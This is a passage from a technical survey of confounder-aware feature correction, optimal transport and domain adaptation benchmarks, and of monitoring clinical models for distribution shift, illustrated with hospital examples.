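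The California housing test had no artificial distortion. McCarter split 20,640 districts at the median income, trained a classifier on the poorer half to predict whether house values were above the median, and tested it on the richer half. The confounders were latitude and longitude, and each of ten runs used 500 districts from each half. Both marginal methods made the classifier less accurate than no correction, while the conditional Gaussian divergence made it more accurate. The features were measured the same way in both halves, so the identity is the correct map in the sense used so far. The improvement over no correction must therefore come from compensating for real differences between the districts, and is little evidence that the method recovers true features.

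The single-cell test used 1,047 cells, each measured by two assays. One assay recorded gene activity as 10 features, and the other recorded the openness of the cell's DNA as 19. With 5 to 100 cells used to fit the map, conditional MMD gave more accurate predictions of the four cell types than marginal MMD. McCarter also computed silhouette scores, which range from −1 to 1 and compare each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Conditional MMD raised the score for cell type from 0.457 to 0.494. The score for cell identity, which groups the two measurements of one cell, rose only from −0.456 to −0.443. The map therefore aligned cell types without bringing each cell's two measurements together. Because the same cells appear on both sides, the gain comes from the extra information in the labels, not from correcting for different mixtures.

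The bladder-cancer test shows the effect of confounding most directly. It used 22,283 gene measurements from two laboratory batches with similar cancer fractions, 4 of 18 samples in one and 5 of 19 in the other. McCarter then removed 7 healthy samples from the first batch, which raised its cancer fraction to 4 of 11, and repeated this ten times with different samples. A good correction gives a high silhouette score for cancer status and a score near 0 for batch.

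| Method | cancer status, before | cancer status, after | batch, before | batch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 0.280 | 0.298 | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| Gaussian transport | 0.301 | 0.293 | −0.028 | −0.033 |
| MMD | 0.312 | 0.297 | −0.021 | −0.037 |
| conditional divergence | 0.312 | 0.321 | −0.020 | −0.028 |
| conditional MMD | 0.311 | 0.320 | −0.018 | −0.028 |

Before the removal, all four corrections improved the score for cancer status, and conditioning made little difference. Afterward, both marginal methods scored slightly below no correction, while both conditional methods scored above it. The differences are small but much larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.001. Those errors measure only the variation from choosing which samples to remove, and every run used the same nine cancer samples.

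Two years later, McCarter (2026), in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration*, tested conditional MMD on a larger scale, using six collections of 39,000 to 483,000 cells, each from 11 to 56 batches, with cell type as the confounder. The score gave 60% weight to preserving biological differences and 40% to mixing the batches. ConDo beat every other method that returns corrected gene measurements on five of the six collections, but only when the better of its affine and location-scale maps was chosen for each collection after scoring. With either map fixed in advance, it beat ComBat, a standard location-scale correction, on four of the six. ConDo also had the cell-type labels that the score uses to measure biological differences, while the ComBat runs did not.

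McCarter then hid some of the labels. When he left the unlabelled cells out of the fit, hiding up to 75% of labels changed the overall score by no more than about 4%. He also put all unlabelled cells into a single group, which becomes marginal MMD when every label is hidden. This substantially reduced the affine map's score but not the location-scale map's. On these collections, restricting the map to location and scale seems to have given much of the protection that conditioning gave the more flexible affine map.

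### Reweighting before matching

If the hospital knows the confounder for patients on both machines, a simpler method is to weight the target recordings so that the groups have the same proportions as in the source, then apply ordinary Gaussian transport. In the two-group example, each patient with seizures gets a weight of $0.25/0.75=1/3$ and each healthy patient a weight of 3. The weighted target means and variances then differ from the source's only because of the machine, and the formula recovers the correct map exactly. The weights are needed only to fit the map. McCarter's experiments compare ConDo only with unweighted methods, so they do not show how much of its advantage this simpler method would share.

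Reweighting wastes some data, since 100 target recordings with these weights give averages about as precise as 43 equally weighted ones. Once the weights are set, it also does not use which group each reading belongs to. If the mixture of groups is symmetric, a mirror-image solution is therefore still possible, which matching the group averages would rule out.

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, a 2013 paper by Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues that McCarter cites, combines class weights with a location-scale transformation and matches the feature distributions by MMD. Methods of this kind can estimate the target's class proportions without target labels, but the features may not determine both the proportions and the map. In the noiseless age example, the source readings spread evenly from 0 to 8 and the target readings from 4 to 8. Weighting the source towards ages 40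 to 80 gives an exact match with the identity map, which is correct, but weighting it towards ages 0 to 40 also gives an exact match, with a map that subtracts 4 from every reading.

ComBat can also take the confounder into account, but it then needs the confounder's value for every new patient. Other methods fit a separate map for each group. McCarter argues against separate maps because they overfit small groups, and because groups that truly need different maps are not comparable enough to combine.

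### Unbalanced transport

Unbalanced transport relaxes the requirement to move all of the source onto all of the target, and penalises any mismatch in the amounts instead. If $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount that pairs source reading $x_i$ with target reading $t_j$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\|x_i-t_j\|^2+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_S\,\|\,P)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_T\,\|\,Q).$$

Here $\gamma_S$ and $\gamma_T$ are the total amounts paired with each source and target reading. The Kullback–Leibler terms penalise differences between these amounts and the data, using a form that allows unequal totals. A large $\tau$ gives ordinary transport, while a small $\tau$ leaves more of the data unmatched.

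Suppose every seizure reading is 5 and every healthy reading is 0, and seizure readings make up 25% of the source and 75% of the target. If the machine has not changed, ordinary transport pairs half of all readings with the wrong group. Unbalanced transport makes only correct pairs as long as $\tau$ is below $25/\ln3\approx23$.

Now suppose that version 2 adds 10 to every reading. Healthy patients on version 2 have a reading of 10, which is closer to the seizure reading of 5 on version 1 than to the healthy reading of 0. With $\tau=20$, unbalanced transport keeps only 14% of the data, and 87% of what it keeps pairs healthy patients on version 2 with patients with seizures on version 1. All the pairs are correct only when $\tau$ is between about 68 and 114. No single value works both with and without the machine change, and an analyst who has only the features cannot tell which range applies.

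McCarter cites 2018 work by Yang and Uhler in which unbalanced transport improved results under label shift. He objects that their approach needs adversarial training, which is hard to get right, and doesn't use known confounders. He considers a different transport method closer to ConDo. It learns the cost of moving each reading by using subsets that are known to correspond, and so implicitly conditions on a categorical confounder.

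### Unobserved confounders

ConDo needs every confounder during training. Suppose the hospital matches patients by seizure status, but the version 2 patients in each group are ten years older, and the feature rises by 1 unit per decade. The fitted map then subtracts 1 unit from every reading, even if the machine has not changed.

McCarter tested this by splitting the simulation's confounder into as many as 32 parts that add up to it. ConDo remained effective when it had all the parts, but with half of them it did no better than the marginal methods. Adding irrelevant variables did little harm, but they were pure noise, so the result does not show that it is safe to condition on a variable like the neurologist's label, whose relation to the recording differs between the machines.

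When the confounders are unknown, an analyst can use control samples instead. McCarter describes CellANOVA, which estimates the difference between batches from samples known to be free of the biological differences under study. Collections assembled from unrelated experiments often have no such samples.

### Confounder values that do not overlap

If version 1 recorded only children and version 2 only adults, no age has readings from both machines, so the analyst cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of the machine. This problem is obvious for a categorical confounder, because all the weights are zero, but it can go unnoticed for a continuous one. The Gaussian kernel gives every age some density, and the method rescales the weights to sum to 1, so it returns a map even when the overlap comes only from the smoothing. The analyst should therefore plot the two distributions of the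 confounder before fitting.

Many batches can be corrected together if a chain of overlaps connects them. McCarter links every two batches that share a cell type, starts from the batch whose cell types are most distinct, and corrects one linked batch at a time to match all those already corrected. The order of correction affected the overall score by 0.03 to 0.07 on four collections and by up to 0.17 on the other two, which had 56 and 24 batches. Overlap also limits where the map can be trusted. A map fitted on patients aged 40 to 80 applies to children only if the machine has the same gain and offset over the children's range of readings.

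### Noise in the new measurement

Confounded shift, like the exactness result for Gaussian transport, assumes that the new machine adds no random noise. If version 2 adds noise, the readings within each group vary more, and a method that matches variances compresses them. In the two-group example with no other change of measurement, noise with a variance of 4 reduces the slope given by the quadratic equation from 1 to 0.75. The group averages do not change, so a line through them would still have a slope of 1. Noise had little effect on the conditional methods in McCarter's simulations, but its variance was only 1, while the readings had standard deviations of roughly 10 to 20.

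### Several maps that fit equally well

Conditional matching excludes many wrong maps but not necessarily all of them. With $d$ features, the averages of $d+1$ groups determine an affine map, unless those averages lie in a space of fewer than $d$ dimensions. Two groups can also be enough. Suppose the analyst transforms the data so that one group has a variance of 1 in every direction. If the other group then has a different variance along each of its principal axes, the map is determined except for whether it reverses each axis. A difference between the group averages along an axis determines that axis's direction.

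McCarter's two-dimensional test lacks this second source of information. It has 200 points in a slanted figure eight, with an upper and a lower loop of the same shape. The loop is the confounder. Classifiers predict whether a point is upper or lower, and also whether it is left or right. The marginal methods did about as well as the conditional ones when the loops had equal shares in both domains, but failed when the upper loop supplied a quarter of the points in one domain and half in the other.

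Matching loop to loop determines which end of the figure is up but not which side is left, because reflecting the figure across the line through the two centres leaves each loop's distribution unchanged. An affine distortion makes this reflection oblique but does not remove the symmetry. The conditional MMD is therefore zero for both the correct map and its mirror image. A classifier using the mirror image would still predict upper and lower correctly but get almost every prediction of left and right wrong, so accuracy on the confounder would not reveal the error.

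The reflection has a negative determinant, so if the optimiser starts from the identity, the log-determinant term keeps it away from the reflection. Conditional MMD has no such term. McCarter acknowledges that neither objective distinguishes between equally good maps, and that the optimiser may not reach a sensible one from its starting point. In a related test, he matched the colours of two photographs, using labels for sky, water and sand. The conditional MMD map produced good colours but its inverse did not, as would happen if the map had nearly collapsed one dimension of colour space.

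For the figure eight, it would be enough to label a few points in both domains as left or right. Using these labels as a second confounder creates groups whose averages lie off the line through the two centres, so the mirror image no longer matches.

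## Accuracy on realistic shifts

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the correct map because they had distorted the data themselves or left the measurements alone. The true readings are rarely available for real shifts, so benchmarks instead measure how often a model's predictions are right on the target. The baseline is a model trained on the labelled source data and used on the target without correction.

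### Eight datasets

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 correction methods on 51 source–target pairs from eight real datasets. Three contain images: office objects from different cameras (Office31), everyday objects in different artistic styles (Office-Home), and handwritten digits from two collections. Two contain text, one from newsgroup posts and the other from Amazon reviews of four kinds of product. The other three cover mushrooms, suspected phishing pages and EEG recordings of imagined movements. The researchers used pretrained networks to turn the object images and the texts into features, then reduced these to 50 or 100 dimensions.

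All the mapping methods tested map source data to the target and train a new classifier, so the benchmark doesn't test maps that keep an old model in use.

For each pair, the researchers randomly split the data five times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They split the training part again to choose each method's settings without target labels. They had already picked the classifier type by its accuracy on the source. The table gives the average percent accuracy on the target.

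| Method | Office31 | Office-Home | digits | newsgroups | Amazon | mushrooms | phishing | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 65 | 56 | 54 | 59 | 70 | 72 | 91 | 55 |
| Gaussian transport | 66 | 57 | 64 | 82 | 70 | 76 | 91 | 61 |
| CORAL | 65 | 57 | 62 | 73 | 70 | 72 | 92 | 62 |
| location-scale map by MMD | 65 | 56 | 55 | 97 | 63 | 85* | – | 50 |
| full optimal transport | 60 | 51 | 61 | 76 | 68 | 63 | 84 | 47 |
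| kernel mean matching | 64 | 54 | 52 | 70 | 57 | 74 | 91 | 52 |
| training on target labels | 89 | 80 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 97 | 64 |

*One direction only; ordinary training scored 67 in that direction.

Gaussian transport and CORAL never fall below ordinary training in these averages, but on half of the datasets Gaussian transport adds at most one percentage point. Across all eight datasets, Gaussian transport averages 71% and CORAL 69%, compared with 65% for ordinary training and 87% for training on target labels. Gaussian transport therefore closes about a quarter of the gap. Lalou and colleagues recommend such simple linear methods as a default when the type of shift is unknown.

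The large gains exceed the variation between splits. From MNIST digits to USPS digits, accuracy rose from 66% with ordinary training to 74% with Gaussian transport. In the other direction, it rose from 43% to 53%. All four figures have a standard deviation of 2 points. On mushrooms, where source and target differ in stalk shape, Gaussian transport gained 4 or 5 points in each direction, with standard deviations of 1 point.

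Full optimal transport can fit shifts that an affine map can't, but it scores below ordinary training on six datasets. One possible reason is that the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of features, which ranges from 30 to 253 in these datasets.

Kernel mean matching scores below ordinary training on five datasets. Lalou and colleagues suggest that in the image datasets, source and target don't cover the same range of features, so no weighting can make the source resemble the target. In their simulated covariate shift, kernel mean matching also helped less with a more flexible classifier, as expected from Storkey's argument. It raised accuracy from 88% to 89%, compared with 80% to 84% with logistic regression.

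### Class proportions and the number of classes

Lalou and colleagues also simulated two shifts that separate the effect of measurement from that of composition. The first moved the features within each class but kept the class proportions the same, and the second changed only the proportions.

| Method | features move within classes | class proportions change |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 66 | 85 |
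| Gaussian transport | 76 | 73 |
| CORAL | 76 | 70 |
| location-scale map by MMD | 76 | 72 |
| full optimal transport | 82 | 57 |
| kernel mean matching | 64 | 85 |
| training on target labels | 82 | 93 |

Full optimal transport is the most accurate of these methods in the first case and the least accurate in the second. It matches the two distributions most closely, so when the class proportions differ, it moves the most readings into the wrong class. The affine maps improve accuracy less in the first case but also reduce it less in the second.

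The same pattern appears in the Amazon reviews, where the task is to predict a rating and the mix of ratings differs between products. The location-scale map lost 7 points and entropic transport lost 8. Even training on target labels scored only 3 points above ordinary training, which left little room for improvement. For nine of the twelve product pairs, Lalou and colleagues found no gap large enough to count as an adaptation problem.

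The clearest success is on the two-class newsgroup posts, where the location-scale map fitted by MMD reached 97% accuracy, compared with 82% for Gaussian transport. Optimal transport with a penalty based on the source classes also reached 97%. Gaussian transport plausibly did worse because the two topics form separate clusters, which a single covariance matrix describes poorly, but the benchmark does not test this.

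On Office31 and Office-Home, training on target labels beats ordinary training by 24 points, yet no method in the table gains more than one point. Lalou and colleagues suggest that the number of classes is a reason, with 31 in Office31 and 65 in Office-Home. Office31 has only about 15 images per class in a typical domain. A single affine map also has to work for every class, and the change from a photograph to a drawing may affect a bicycle's features differently from a mug's.

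### EEG recordings from two sessions

The EEG dataset is the closest of the eight to the hospital's problem. Nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue in two sessions of 288 trials each. For each person, the first session is the source and the second is the target. Each trial has 253 features, computed from the covariance between electrodes.

CORAL raised accuracy for eight of the nine people and left the ninth unchanged. The largest gain was from 59% to 77%, and the average rose from 55% to 62%, compared with 64% from training on second-session labels. Gaussian transport raised accuracy for seven people and lowered it by one point for the other two. The standard deviation between splits was typically 4 to 10 points for each person, so most individual gains are uncertain. The consistent direction of the changes across people is better evidence of improvement.

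Two properties of this shift favour linear matching. The mix of cases should barely change, because the person is the same in both sessions and the experimenters decide which movements to request. The sessions also seem to differ mostly in their means and covariances, since methods that use only these succeed. Full optimal transport, which allows a more flexible map, did worse, scoring 47%. Each session's training part has about 230 trials, fewer than the number of features, so even the linear methods depend on the kind of regularisation described in section three.

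A new machine with new patients would share only some of these properties. The hardware may change the features in a similar way, but the early version 2 patients are mostly healthy, and the mapping methods lost accuracy under that condition in the simulations.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Most correction methods have settings, such as a bandwidth or the strength of regularisation. An analyst with target labels could try several values and keep the most accurate, but these methods are usually used because target labels are missing. Lalou and colleagues found that many of the original papers used target labels to choose the settings or did not explain how the settings were chosen.

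Several scores that need no target labels were tested by measuring each score's correlation with true target accuracy over many combinations of method, dataset and split.

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| circular validation | whether source labels survive a round trip through the target | 0.71 |
| importance weighting | source accuracy, with more weight on examples that resemble the target | 0.56 |
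| MixVal | consistency of predictions on mixtures of target examples | 0.34 |
| prediction entropy | how confident the predictions on the target are | at most 0.06 |

Two other scores, one based on the similarity of target predictions and one on weighting in a learned feature space, also had correlations of at most 0.06. Confidence is unreliable because a wrong map can move target examples far from the decision threshold, where the model is confident.

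Circular validation adapts from source to target and predicts the target labels. It then treats those predictions as true, adapts back from target to source, and compares the predicted source labels with the real ones. Even when this score is near 1, target accuracy can be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

The two-group example shows how that can happen. The percentile map between source and target is invertible, so mapping a label to the target and back returns it to its original reading. With unlimited data, circular validation would report the old model's source accuracy of 95%, although the model is wrong for 49% of target patients. A map that completely swapped the two classes would also pass. The score can reveal a correction that loses information, but not one that consistently pairs the wrong groups.

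Choosing settings without target labels lowers accuracy more for some methods than for others. Averaged over the real datasets, Gaussian transport would have scored about 2 points higher with settings chosen by target accuracy, and CORAL less than half a point higher. Both have few settings to choose. Kernel mean matching would have gained 9 points on the Amazon reviews. On the EEG recordings, the location-scale map scored 50% with settings chosen without target labels and 58% with settings chosen using them, compared with 55% for ordinary training.

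Even the label-free results are slightly optimistic. For each method, Lalou and colleagues report the score that gave the highest average target accuracy over the real datasets, and they used target labels to choose it. An analyst with a new dataset would have to rely on their recommendation or choose a score without evidence.

### Networks trained to match features

Lalou and colleagues also tested neural networks that match internal features during training. The next table includes Deep CORAL and the MMD-based deep adaptation network from section two. For both, the researchers tried values of $\lambda$, the weight on the discrepancy, from 0.00001 to 1,000. Each figure comes from a single split to limit computing time, so differences of a point or two mean little.

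| Method | Settings chosen with target labels? | digits | Office31 | Office-Home | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | – | 85 | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| deep adaptation network | no | 86 | 75 | 56 | 53 |
| deep adaptation network | yes | 91 | 79 | 61 | 55 |
| Deep CORAL | no | 93 | 77 | 59 | 54 |
| Deep CORAL | yes | 93 | 82 | 63 | 54 |
| training on target labels | – | 98 | 96 | 83 | 56 |

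The deep adaptation network beats ordinary training on all four datasets when its settings are tuned on target labels, but scores lower on three of them when those labels are not used. A study that tuned on target labels would therefore have reported a consistent improvement.

Deep CORAL keeps its 8-point gain on the digits either way. DeepJDOT, a network that uses optimal transport to match features and labels together, gains 4 or 5 points on each image dataset without target labels. Its advantage on the object images is consistent with the earlier argument for matching comparable cases, although the target labels it matches are only predictions.

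On the EEG recordings, none of these networks improved on ordinary training when their settings were chosen without labels, and the accuracy of an adversarial network fell to 41%. Gaussian transport on the covariance features reached 61%. With 288 trials per session, choosing good features mattered more than using a flexible network.

In medical imaging, the target dataset is often small and less varied than the source. Koskinioti, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Size does not Fit All* that Gaussian transport is too restrictive in this case because it requires the same number of internal features in both domains. Their method for outlining structures in scans gives each domain its own feature space and compares the spaces through the eigenvalues of their covariances.

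Rotating the features does not change their eigenvalues, so comparing eigenvalues alone could not detect the swapped EEG leads of section three. The method therefore adds a second cost, based on the overlap between known source outlines and predicted target outlines. Koskinioti and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier transport methods, but these do not establish a gain over ordinary training.

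The pretrained features in SKADA-Bench come from older image networks and sentence encoders. Features from larger models may differ less between domains, leaving less to correct, or may differ in ways that are harder to undo with one affine map. The benchmark's scores can't show which is more common.

### When the origin of the data predicts the label

Earlier benchmarks had already cast doubt on the advantage of matching. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in 2020 to compare methods for domain generalization, in which a model is trained on several labelled domains and tested on a new one. Their protocol tunes every method, including ordinary training, with a comparable search over settings. Koh and colleagues introduced WILDS, a collection of shifts that arise in practice, in 2021, and Sagawa and colleagues extended it to unsupervised adaptation in 2022.

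*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on DomainBed to study provenance shift, a change in the relation between a text's origin and its label. Suppose a model is being trained to detect mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals. One hospital selected notes likely to contain such mentions, so the model can learn to recognise that hospital's abbreviations instead of the mentions. When the hospital stops selecting notes, the abbreviations no longer predict the label.

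The experiments use real texts, resampled to control the proportions of classes and origins. In training, about 20% of texts from one origin and 80% from the other are positive. In the main test, these percentages are reversed. In both cases, each origin supplies half of the texts and half of all texts are positive, so the mix of origins and the overall class proportions stay the same.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of origin and label it handles worst. For each method and dataset, Tan and colleagues tried 16 random settings, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and then repeated the training with five random seeds. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in the reversed test, with standard deviations.

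| Method | drug abuse in notes | mortality from notes | hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 83 ± 3 | 37 ± 6 | 51 ± 5 |
| MMD | 85 ± 2 | 38 ± 4 | 51 ± 4 |
| CORAL | 85 ± 5 | 40 ± 4 | 49 ± 4 |
| repeating texts from small groups | 87 ± 2 | 47 ± 4 | 58 ± 4 |
| discarding texts from large groups | 87 ± 2 | 47 ± 5 | 61 ± 5 |

Any gain in accuracy from MMD or CORAL over ordinary training is within the variation between seeds. Balancing the groups raises accuracy by 7 to 10 points on the two harder tasks. This holds even when the balancing is done by discarding data, which would remove 60% of the training texts at these proportions. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when the attribute was sex, race or genre instead of origin. They note that the small and inconsistent gains from more complex methods match the findings of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

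Marginal matching is a poor objective here because the difference in class proportions sets a lower bound on error. If the features had the same distribution for both origins, a classifier's error rates on the two would sum to at least $0.8-0.2=0.6$ on the training data. The label loss penalizes such features, so a setting that preserves accuracy probably applies little matching and behaves much like ordinary training.

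Tan and colleagues derive a different condition, a form of conditional matching in which predictions should be independent of origin among texts with the same label. An adversarial method that aims directly at this condition averaged only 56% accuracy over the three tasks, compared with 57% for ordinary training, so the right objective did not guarantee a good result. Discarding texts to balance the data, which removed the misleading correlation before training, averaged 65%.

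Tan and colleagues also varied the proportions in the test data gradually. Worst-group accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the logarithm of the ratio between the two origins' positive rates moved away from its training value. The line explained 86% to 97% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy under the training proportions was a poor predictor of accuracy after the reversal. The experiments cover only two origins, two labels and one direction of reversal. They call adjustment for continuous confounders an open question.

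### Regression

Distorting the features can harm regression more than classification, because a classifier's prediction changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. Suppose a model estimates how far people have turned their heads, from a feature that equals the angle in degrees. The source angles are spread evenly from −60 to 60 and the target angles from −30 to 30, and the camera is the same. Matching the target variance to the source variance doubles every target reading, so the model predicts 60 degrees for someone at 30. The rMSE is 17 degrees, but a classifier that distinguishes left from right would still be correct for everyone.

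Chen, Wang and colleagues argued in 2021 that adaptation for regression should preserve the scale of the features. Part of their evidence was an experiment with batch normalization, a common network layer that standardises features within each batch. According to Sim and Kim's *WhiteCon* (2026), adaptation for regression worked better with this layer switched off. Chen and colleagues' method compares the subspaces spanned by the source and target features (the directions in which they vary), but not the features' scale.

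*DARE-GRAM* (2023) identifies a weakness in that method. If a batch contains at least as many examples as there are features, its feature vectors can span the whole space. The source and target subspaces are then identical and the distance between them is zero, however much the domains differ. *DARE-GRAM* instead proposes aligning the inverse of the matrix that linear regression uses to compute its coefficients. It also matches the scale of the target features to that of the source features, rather than leaving it unchanged.

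*WhiteCon* replaces the original feature scale by whitening each domain's features separately, which reduces the Gaussian distance between the domains to zero. Sim and Kim report better results than existing methods on transfer between men and women in two collections of head-pose images, and on images of objects in different positions. They also found no consistent relation between feature scale and accuracy, which counts against a simple rule that the original scale must be preserved.

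That result comes from an easier setting, because the method has labels for 5% of the target images. Training can use these labels to correct predictions that are consistently too large, as in the head-turning example. Sim and Kim justify whitening by its effect on the variance of the regression coefficients. But in ordinary least squares, any invertible linear change of the features leaves the predictions unchanged, so lower variance in the coefficients can't by itself explain the improvement. Agreement between the domains or more stable training is a more likely cause.

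A model already in use may have to be adapted without target labels and with its final layer fixed. *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment* (2024) considers this case and attributes the failures of several existing methods to their effect on the source features. A regression network may use only a few of its feature directions, and if adaptation moves the target features out of those directions, the final layer receives inputs it was not trained to use. The paper's method finds the directions that the source features occupy, then matches means and variances only within them. This excludes directions with almost no variance, where a Gaussian divergence is unstable, but the method still assumes that the target values have the same spread as the source values.

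## Relying on a corrected model in use

After correcting its version 2 recordings, a hospital can measure how much they still differ from version 1, but it usually has too few diagnoses to measure the model's accuracy. A small remaining discrepancy means that the two sets of features have similar distributions. The model can still be wrong about every patient, so a small discrepancy doesn't establish that the correction worked.

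### Two classes that exchange places

Suppose half the patients on each machine have seizures. On version 1, readings are spread evenly from 0 to 2 for healthy patients and from 8 to 10 for patients with seizures, so a model that flags readings above 5 makes no errors. Version 2 has the opposite polarity and an offset, so it reports $10-L$ for a true amplitude $L$. Its readings are from 8 to 10 for healthy patients and from 0 to 2 for patients with seizures.

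The classes have swapped places, but the overall distribution is the same on both machines. MMD is therefore zero for every kernel. The Gaussian distance is also zero, because both datasets have a mean of 5 and a variance of 16.3. Gaussian transport returns the identity map, gradient descent starting from the identity leaves it unchanged, and the old model misdiagnoses every version 2 patient.

Everything else the hospital can compute without diagnoses looks normal too. The model still flags half the patients, and the readings are as far from its threshold as before, so its confidence has not changed.

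In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) construct a similar failure for models that learn shared features. In their data, the classes differ in vertical position and the domains differ in horizontal position, so a model that keeps only the vertical position separates the source classes and matches the domains exactly. The target error is below 0.1% if the upper class is the same in both domains and above 99% if the target labels are swapped, even though the unlabelled data and the trained model are the same in both cases.

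In another of their setups, training from random starting points reached two equally good solutions about equally often, but the squared error on the target was below 0.001 for one and about 0.33 for the other. They prove that when the source error and the mismatch between feature distributions are both zero, the target error equals the rate at which the two domains' labelling rules disagree. Like $\lambda$ in the earlier upper bound, that rate is unknown without target labels.

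### Detecting a shift

A large discrepancy is more informative than a small one. If the MMD exceeds its threshold, the features have probably changed, but the hospital still doesn't know whether the change harms the model or which map would undo it. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) warn against treating adaptation as a substitute for detection, because the data may shift in a way the adaptation method was not designed for. They tested this with TabPFN, a network that makes predictions for tables of data, using a version its developers had trained to cope with drift. On 14 datasets, that version's accuracy on shifted data was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than the ordinary version's.

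Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared MMD with simpler alarms on images from MNIST (digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects). They added noise, rotated and shifted images, made small adversarial changes, and removed images of one class, changing 10% to 100% of the affected images. Each alarm used a 5% significance level and 10 to 10,000 target images, except that they limited MMD to 1,000 because of the computation it requires.

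Some alarms used the raw pixels, and others used a shorter description of each image, such as the class probabilities from an existing classifier. The main alternative to MMD was to run a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature, measuring the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A Bonferroni correction made each test stricter to account for the number of tests. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each alarm detected.

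| Alarm | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate tests on classifier outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% |
| separate tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% |
| MMD on features from an untrained encoder | 20% | 43% | 61% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% |
| classifier trained to tell source from target | 1% | 21% | 51% |

Separate tests on the classifier's outputs detected shift best overall, so a hospital can use its existing model to check for shift. Removing images of one class was among the hardest shifts to detect. With 1,000 images, the best separate tests detected it 40% of the time and the best MMD test 30%. Failing to detect a shift is therefore weak evidence that two populations have the same composition, which marginal matching requires.

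### False alarms from harmless changes

Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected did no harm. In one dataset, the source photographs showed objects from one half-circle of angles and the target photographs from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier remained accurate. The tests also detected a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

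More data make such alarms more common. In the earlier two-group example, suppose the machine has not changed and the share of patients with seizures rises from 25% to 30%. The old model's error barely changes, but the MMD between the two populations is 0.049 with a bandwidth of 3. With 1,000 recordings from each population, this is well below the conservative threshold of 0.154 from section two. With 20,000 from each, the threshold falls to 0.034, so the alarm will almost always sound.

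Nguyen and Bergström's team measured how often detectors raise alarms on harmful and harmless shifts in real data. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, and set each detector to raise false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches. An MMD detector raised the alarm in 68% to 100% of trials on the seven harmful shifts. It also raised the alarm in every trial on five of the seven harmless shifts, including one that increased the model's accuracy by 9.4 points.

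Their own method, CALD, briefly retrains the final part of the network to contradict its original predictions on the new data while staying correct on labelled source examples. These aims conflict when the new data resemble the source, so CALD raises the alarm when the error on the labelled examples is unusually low. It gave fewer false alarms than the MMD detector, but still nearly always raised the alarm on two of the harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor based only on features can track harm perfectly. The change in accuracy depends on how many cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but a feature-based monitor also responds to movement elsewhere.

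A hospital dataset shows both harmless and harmful change. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that samples many variants of a model's final layer and raises an alarm when one of them disagrees with the original more than expected. The performance of a model trained on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days barely fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. A model trained instead on patients aged 18 to 52 performed worse on groups with more older patients, and all the monitors detected the shift.

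D3M was also more sensitive than MMD in the tests on images. With 50 tissue images from a different hospital, where the classifier was less accurate, D3M detected the shift in 99% of trials, compared with 69% for MMD with a learned kernel.

Repeated testing adds false alarms. Without any shift, thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulates 30-day monitoring with five detectors, including MMD. In these simulations, a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms but often made real drift harder to detect.

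### Changes that do not affect the features

A monitor that relies only on the recordings, even one designed to detect harm, cannot detect the exchanged classes or a new definition of a seizure. For example, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. A second model trained on the hospital's version 1 data would predict no errors for the exchanged classes, because the version 2 recordings look the same.

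Detecting such changes requires some information about outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate tests for changes in the data and changes in performance. It notes that performance tests need labels, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. The delay depends on the task. A hospital learns within two weeks whether a prediction of death within 14 days was right, but a seizure diagnosis may take much longer to confirm.

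### How a wrong correction affects patients

Suppose a hospital adopts a risk model from another hospital with sicker patients. The model estimates the log-odds of death as $x-2$, where $x$ is a severity score that both hospitals measure in the same way, and its estimates are correct at both. Scores follow $N(0,1)$ at the original hospital and $N(-1,1)$ at the adopting one. Both MMD and Gaussian transport would match the distributions by adding 1 to the score of every patient at the adopting hospital.

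| At the new hospital | without correction (true risk) | after matching |
|---|---|---|
| risk for a patient with $x=0$ | 12% | 27% |
| average risk | 7% | 16% |
| patients above a 20% treatment threshold | 5% | 27% |

The correction multiplies every patient's estimated odds of death by 2.7, and five times as many patients cross the treatment threshold. It raises every score by the same amount, so the patients' ranking does not change, and an evaluation that checks only whether patients who die have higher scores than those who survive would not reveal the error. If the new hospital had sicker patients instead, the correction would lower everyone's estimated risk, and some patients would miss treatment they need.

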